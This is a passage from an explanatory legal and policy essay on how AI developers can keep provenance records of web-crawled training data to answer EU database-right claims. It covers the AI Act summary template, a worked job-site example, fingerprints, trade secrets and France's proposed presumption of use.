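The rule on domains doesn't apply to pages from a public archive. The template treats Common Crawl snapshots as public datasets. A provider has to name and link to a public dataset only if it is large, meaning it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type the provider used. The provider describes the other datasets in general terms. A provider that gets all its web text from Common Crawl therefore doesn't have to name any domain.

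The mandatory part of the summary also leaves out material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the provider also trains the model on it. The provider therefore doesn't have to disclose the live job listings its chatbot looks up, even though this use is the most likely to harm a job site.

The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain that isn't on the list. The AI Office checks whether the provider has filled in the template properly, but does not check whether it used a particular site.

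In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the advocacy group Open Future criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so the largest corpus in it can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

### What providers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) discloses less than the template asks for. Under the heading for the most relevant domains, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but names no specific domains. It reports crawling from approximately 2018 to December 2025 and using text from Common Crawl, but does not identify the Common Crawl snapshots.

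In the summary, OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and describes it as designed to respect robots.txt and not to access password-protected content. For public web datasets, OpenAI says it takes steps to apply opt-outs where they are available. A job site could check its own robots.txt history against these statements, but it couldn't find out from them how many listings OpenAI had copied.

Other providers have done much the same. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries by early August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). No provider had named the websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl hadn't said which version they used.

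The lab has since found 80 summaries and believes 46 more models should have one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades most summaries from the largest AI companies in the C range for transparency and lower for usefulness. The French company Pleias has the highest grade for both. Pleias trains on openly licensed text, so disclosure carries less legal risk for it than for a company that crawls the whole web.

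### Why a list of domains can't settle the claim

Even a perfectly completed template would leave unanswered most questions under Article 7(5). If a job site with 200,000 listings found its domain on the list, the entry would look the same whether twelve monthly crawls had copied 2% of the site or 24%.

A range of months for the whole crawl is also too vague to show whether the crawler visited the site before or after the site reserved its rights. If the range is as long as OpenAI's, it may not even show whether Article 4 applied, because member states had until June 2021 to introduce the exception.

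If a university's domain is on the list, the provider may have copied its press releases, its online dictionary or both. A domain's absence from the list proves little, especially for a start-up's crawl, because a glossary of 2,000 short entries is unlikely to be among the 1,000 largest sources even if the crawler saved every entry.

The names of the Common Crawl snapshots would often be more useful to a database maker than the list of domains, because the maker could count its own records in Common Crawl's public index. That count would be an upper limit on how many of those records the developer took from Common Crawl. The maker still wouldn't know whether the developer had downloaded the whole snapshots or how many records had survived the filters.

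### A record for the job site

A provenance record needs fields that match the legal questions. The example below is for a developer in Munich that ran its own crawler for twelve months. Each month the crawler saved 4,000 random listings from a job site in Vienna, which kept the same 200,000 listings online all year. The site's robots.txt file has barred AI crawlers since June 2026.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to decide |
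|---|---|---|
| Site and section | The job site, only addresses that begin with "/jobs/" | Which database to measure against |
| Snapshots | Twelve, from December 2025 to November 2026 | Whether the taking was repeated and systematic |
| Addresses and fetch times | 48,000 rows, one for each saved page | Whether protection had begun or ended |
| Content fingerprints | One for each page and one for each listing's text | Whether two copies hold the same text |
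| Distinct listings copied | 43,056 | How much the developer took |
| Estimated size of the section | 200,000, from a sitemap tested every month | Coverage, which is 21.5% |
| Reservation at fetch time | None found until May, ban in robots.txt from June | Whether Article 4 can apply |
| Access conditions | Public pages, no login, site's speed limit respected | Whether access was lawful |
| Server location | Frankfurt for crawling, storage and training | Which country's law applies |
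| Upstream source | None, own crawler | Who else copied the listings |
| Filtering result | 4,306 listings kept, 38,750 deleted | What the corpus still holds |
| Later use | Trained one model, corpus not published | How the copying could harm the site |

Because each row has a fetch time, the developer can split the total at the date of the reservation. The last six snapshots contain 22,831 different listings, of which the developer already had 2,606. If a court counts only the takings after the reservation, the developer has to defend taking 11.4% of the site rather than 21.5%.

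The record gives both sides the same figure to argue about, though it doesn't establish whether either share is substantial. It also shows the developer's mistake. If someone had read the June entry and stopped the crawler, all the copying would have taken place before the reservation.

Each row counted in these totals describes one saved page. The row for the nurse's advertisement in Graz might contain the listing number, the time of the request in March, the two fingerprints, the version of robots.txt that the crawler found, and a note that the filter removed the text for being too short. The developer should also keep the robots.txt file and any terms of use it checked, because a site can change both at any time.

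An entry of "none found" should mean that the crawler looked for a reservation. If it didn't look, the entry should be "not checked". A developer that leaves the field blank in both cases will struggle to prove later that a site had no reservation.

A developer that had downloaded the twelve snapshots from a public archive would need a different entry for the upstream source, listing the archive's name, the files downloaded, and the date and place of the download. The fetch times would still be those of the original crawl, so the developer would also need to record whether the site had reserved its rights by the day of the download.

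### Recording pages or sites

A table of monthly totals with one row per site is small and easy to read, but it can't be the only record because it doesn't show how many listings the snapshots have in common.

A developer that can't store every row can keep a sketch for each site and snapshot. A sketch is a small summary, about 12 kilobytes in a common version, that software can use to estimate the number of different listings to within about 1%. Unlike ordinary totals, sketches from several months can be merged without counting the same listing twice. But a sketch doesn't identify the listings, so it can't show whether the crawler took a particular group of them.

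It is probably most practical to log every page automatically, and to work out the number of distinct records and the site's size only where they might matter. Choosing those sites by page count can miss small databases that the crawler copied completely. Comparing the number of saved URLs with the number in each site's sitemap would be a better test. Any site whose owner complains should also get a full record.

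### Keeping fingerprints instead of copies

A developer may not be allowed to preserve the evidence by keeping every page it saved. Article 4 lets it keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and storing pages in case somebody sues isn't clearly mining.

The developer can avoid most of this problem by logging fingerprints, which are short codes like the digests that Common Crawl uses to compare pages. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody can reconstruct an advertisement from the code alone. If the job site claims that the developer copied a certain listing, the site can supply the text, and the developer can compute its fingerprint and look for it in the log.

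This works only if the developer prepares the text exactly as it did the first time, since one extra space changes an ordinary fingerprint. The record should therefore include the version of the software that extracted and cleaned the text. A separate fingerprint of the listing also helps, because changes elsewhere on the page don't affect it. A failed match is only weak evidence that the developer never had the listing, because the site may have edited it since.

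Even a log of web addresses can contain some of a database's contents. An address ending in "nurse-graz-full-time" includes the job, the place and the hours. A cautious developer could instead keep the listing number and a fingerprint of the full address, but this would make the log harder to audit.

Routine deletion becomes risky once a claim arrives. Courts can order measures to preserve evidence under Article 7 of Directive 2004/48/EC, and a developer that destroys the disputed pages after learning of the claim will look as if it is hiding something. It should stop deleting pages from the claimant's site and restrict access to them until the dispute is over.

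### How far to reconstruct old snapshots

Many corpora were built before anyone kept provenance records for them, but a developer can often recover part of the missing history. If the corpus still has page addresses, the developer can match them to Common Crawl's index to find the fetch times and snapshots. FineWeb makes this easy because it includes each text's address, crawl date and snapshot name. Common Crawl also keeps the robots.txt files its crawler received, and web archives may have sites' old terms of use.

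Other facts may be impossible to recover. If a compiler removed duplicates and threw away the list of what it deleted, nobody can tell from the corpus how often it copied a listing. An old server's location may be recorded only in a cloud company's invoices.

A developer reconstructing provenance records can sensibly start with corpora it still uses, copies on EU servers and sites that the crawler probably copied almost completely. For the public summary of a model released before August 2025, the AI Act lets a provider leave gaps if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as the provider explains them. The developer should likewise mark which entries in a reconstructed record are estimates and explain how it made them, because an unmarked guess could discredit the accurate entries.

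### What existing formats already record

A developer can use existing formats to record sources. Crawl archives normally use WARC, a standard file format that stores each page with its address and the time of the request, and the archives' indexes make those details searchable. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a format for describing datasets so that software can read and load them. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audits the sources and licences of AI datasets and has tracked how websites restrict crawlers.

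| Field | Crawl archive and index | Croissant | Data Provenance Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and section | Host and address, but not the section | Only if the compiler adds it | Sources of a dataset, but not sections |
| Fetch time and snapshot | Yes | Collection period, or times for each item if added | No times for each page |
| Fingerprint | For each page | For the dataset's files | No |
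| Distinct records | An auditor can count them | An auditor can count them if the data include addresses | No |
| Site size | No | No | No |
| Reservation | robots.txt, stored separately | Only if the compiler adds it | robots.txt and terms, for the sites it audited |
| Access conditions | The server's reply, but not the terms | The dataset's licence, not the site's terms | Terms, for the sites it audited |
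| Copying location | No | No | No |
| Upstream source | Not needed for the original crawl | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering result | No | The method, but not normally the result for each page | No |

Crawl archives provide the best evidence of what a crawler fetched, while Croissant better describes what a compiler did afterwards. A compiler could combine them by keeping the index rows for the pages it used, adding columns for the section, the reservation and the filtering result, and describing those columns in a Croissant file. The audits are most useful for their method of checking a site's terms as well as its robots.txt file, since the two can contradict each other.

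None of the three formats has a standard place for the site's size or the location of every copy, so the developer has to add both.

### Cost and trade secrets

Storage is the smaller part of the cost. If a developer uses 96 snapshots of 2.2 billion pages each and stores 200 bytes per page, the log would take up about 42 terabytes before compression. At €20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost about €850 a month. If the snapshots come from Common Crawl, the developer can rely on the public index for most of this data and store only its own additions.

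Staff time costs more. Software can record fetch times automatically, but someone may have to work out which addresses on a site hold records and whether its sitemap is accurate. Nobody can do this by hand for 34 million domains, which is another reason to limit it to sites that the crawler copied heavily or whose owners complain.

Developers also worry about trade secrets, because rivals could learn from a complete log which sources they chose and how they filtered them. The Commission accepted this concern, and its template doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. But a developer can keep a detailed log without publishing it. If a job site asks about its own listings, the developer can share that site's totals and reveal very little about the rest of the corpus.

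In litigation, a court can limit who sees confidential material. Chambers notes that the Trade Secrets Directive requires safeguards for confidential information in legal proceedings. The parties might, for example, let an independent expert count the listings without giving the job site access to the whole log. Restricting access to a record is therefore a better way to protect trade secrets than not keeping one.

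### Why a developer might prefer not to know

The example record would help the job site's lawyers, since it shows that the crawler found a ban in June and kept crawling for another six months. A developer might conclude that it would be better off without a log.

The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that rightsholders must prove that a provider used their content, and that even the public summary may expose providers to legal claims. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, writes that rightsholders cannot independently inspect a corpus, which leaves the summary as their only routine source of information.

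Database makers have one source of their own, their server logs, if the developer crawled their sites directly. A web server normally logs the time of each request, the page and the visitor's internet address, and OpenAI publishes the addresses that its crawlers use. A job site's operator who kept these logs could count the 43,056 listings without the developer's help, but couldn't learn from them that the filter later removed 90% of the listings or which country the developer stored them in.

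Without a log, a developer could therefore lose evidence that would help it answer damaging records kept by the site. This matters most for the exceptions, because a party relying on one normally has to prove that it met the conditions. But if the developer downloaded a public archive, the site's logs show only the archive's crawler, and the developer has more to gain from keeping quiet.

Courts can reduce that advantage. Under Article 6 of Directive 2004/48/EC, a party that has presented reasonably available evidence can ask the court to order its opponent to produce specific evidence that the opponent controls, subject to the protection of confidential information. For example, a job site might show that a chatbot reproduces dozens of its listings, typing errors included, and then ask for the developer's records about the site. If the developer kept no such records, the court might order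 access to the corpus itself, which could be much more disruptive.

German courts can also expect a party to explain facts that only it knows. If the party simply denies the claim, the court may accept its opponent's account. The job site would still need enough evidence to make its claim plausible.

A provenance log is most useful to a developer that took little or stopped when it found a reservation. A developer that copied most of a site and ignored its reservation has a short-term interest in keeping poor records, so voluntary record-keeping will probably be weakest in the cases where database makers need it most.

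### Proposals to presume use

A bill by the French senator Laure Darcos would shift some of the burden of proof to AI providers. According to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), the Senate adopted it unanimously in April. In a civil dispute, a court would presume that a provider had used a protected work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption with evidence that it hadn't used the work.

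By mid-November, the bill wasn't yet law and had slipped to seventh place on the National Assembly's agenda (Burnod, *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur*, 2026). The Assembly's culture committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November, but it was uncertain whether the full chamber would reach the bill (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). Anyone who wants to rely on the presumption should check its status and current wording.

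Critics say the bill would require an impossible negative proof. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) makes this argument and warns that the law could lead to many more lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, also opposes the bill and would prefer a tax.

The objection is strong against a developer with no records, but weaker against one that logs every page. That developer can search its log for the job site's domain and show that its corpus contains nothing from there. This isn't complete proof, since another site may have republished the same advertisement. The developer would also have to search for the text or its fingerprint.

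The presumption would probably not help much with a database right claim. Le Fil IA describes it as covering works under copyright or a related right, and French law treats database producers' rights separately from both. Even if a court extended it to databases, the presumption would establish only that the developer had used some of the contents. The job site would still have to show how much the developer copied and what harm that caused.

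Chambers reports that the European Parliament called for greater transparency and a licensing market in a resolution of 10 March 2026. The resolution doesn't change the law, but the European Commission has since begun reviewing the copyright rules. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief, lists a rebuttable presumption of use among the major barriers to data access that the current opt-out system avoids.

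Biga's concern about costs is reasonable for small developers, which might have to answer many weak claims. A narrower presumption could apply only where a provider had failed to keep specified records. That would reward good record-keeping without penalising every company that trains on web data. For database claims, the presumption would also need to cover the amount taken, for instance by accepting the database maker's estimate unless the developer could produce a better one.

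### What only the database maker can show

A provenance log can't show how much the job site spent on obtaining, checking or presenting its listings, or whether employers cancelled their contracts because of the developer's product. The site has to prove both from its own accounts, contracts and visitor figures.

The log can still help test that evidence if it identifies individual listings. If the site's staff found 20,000 of its listings by telephone, as in the earlier example, the site can supply those listing numbers for comparison with the log. A random crawl with the same overall coverage, 21.5%, would have copied about 4,300 of them. If the log contains 15,000 of them, the crawler took three quarters of the listings that were most expensive to obtain.
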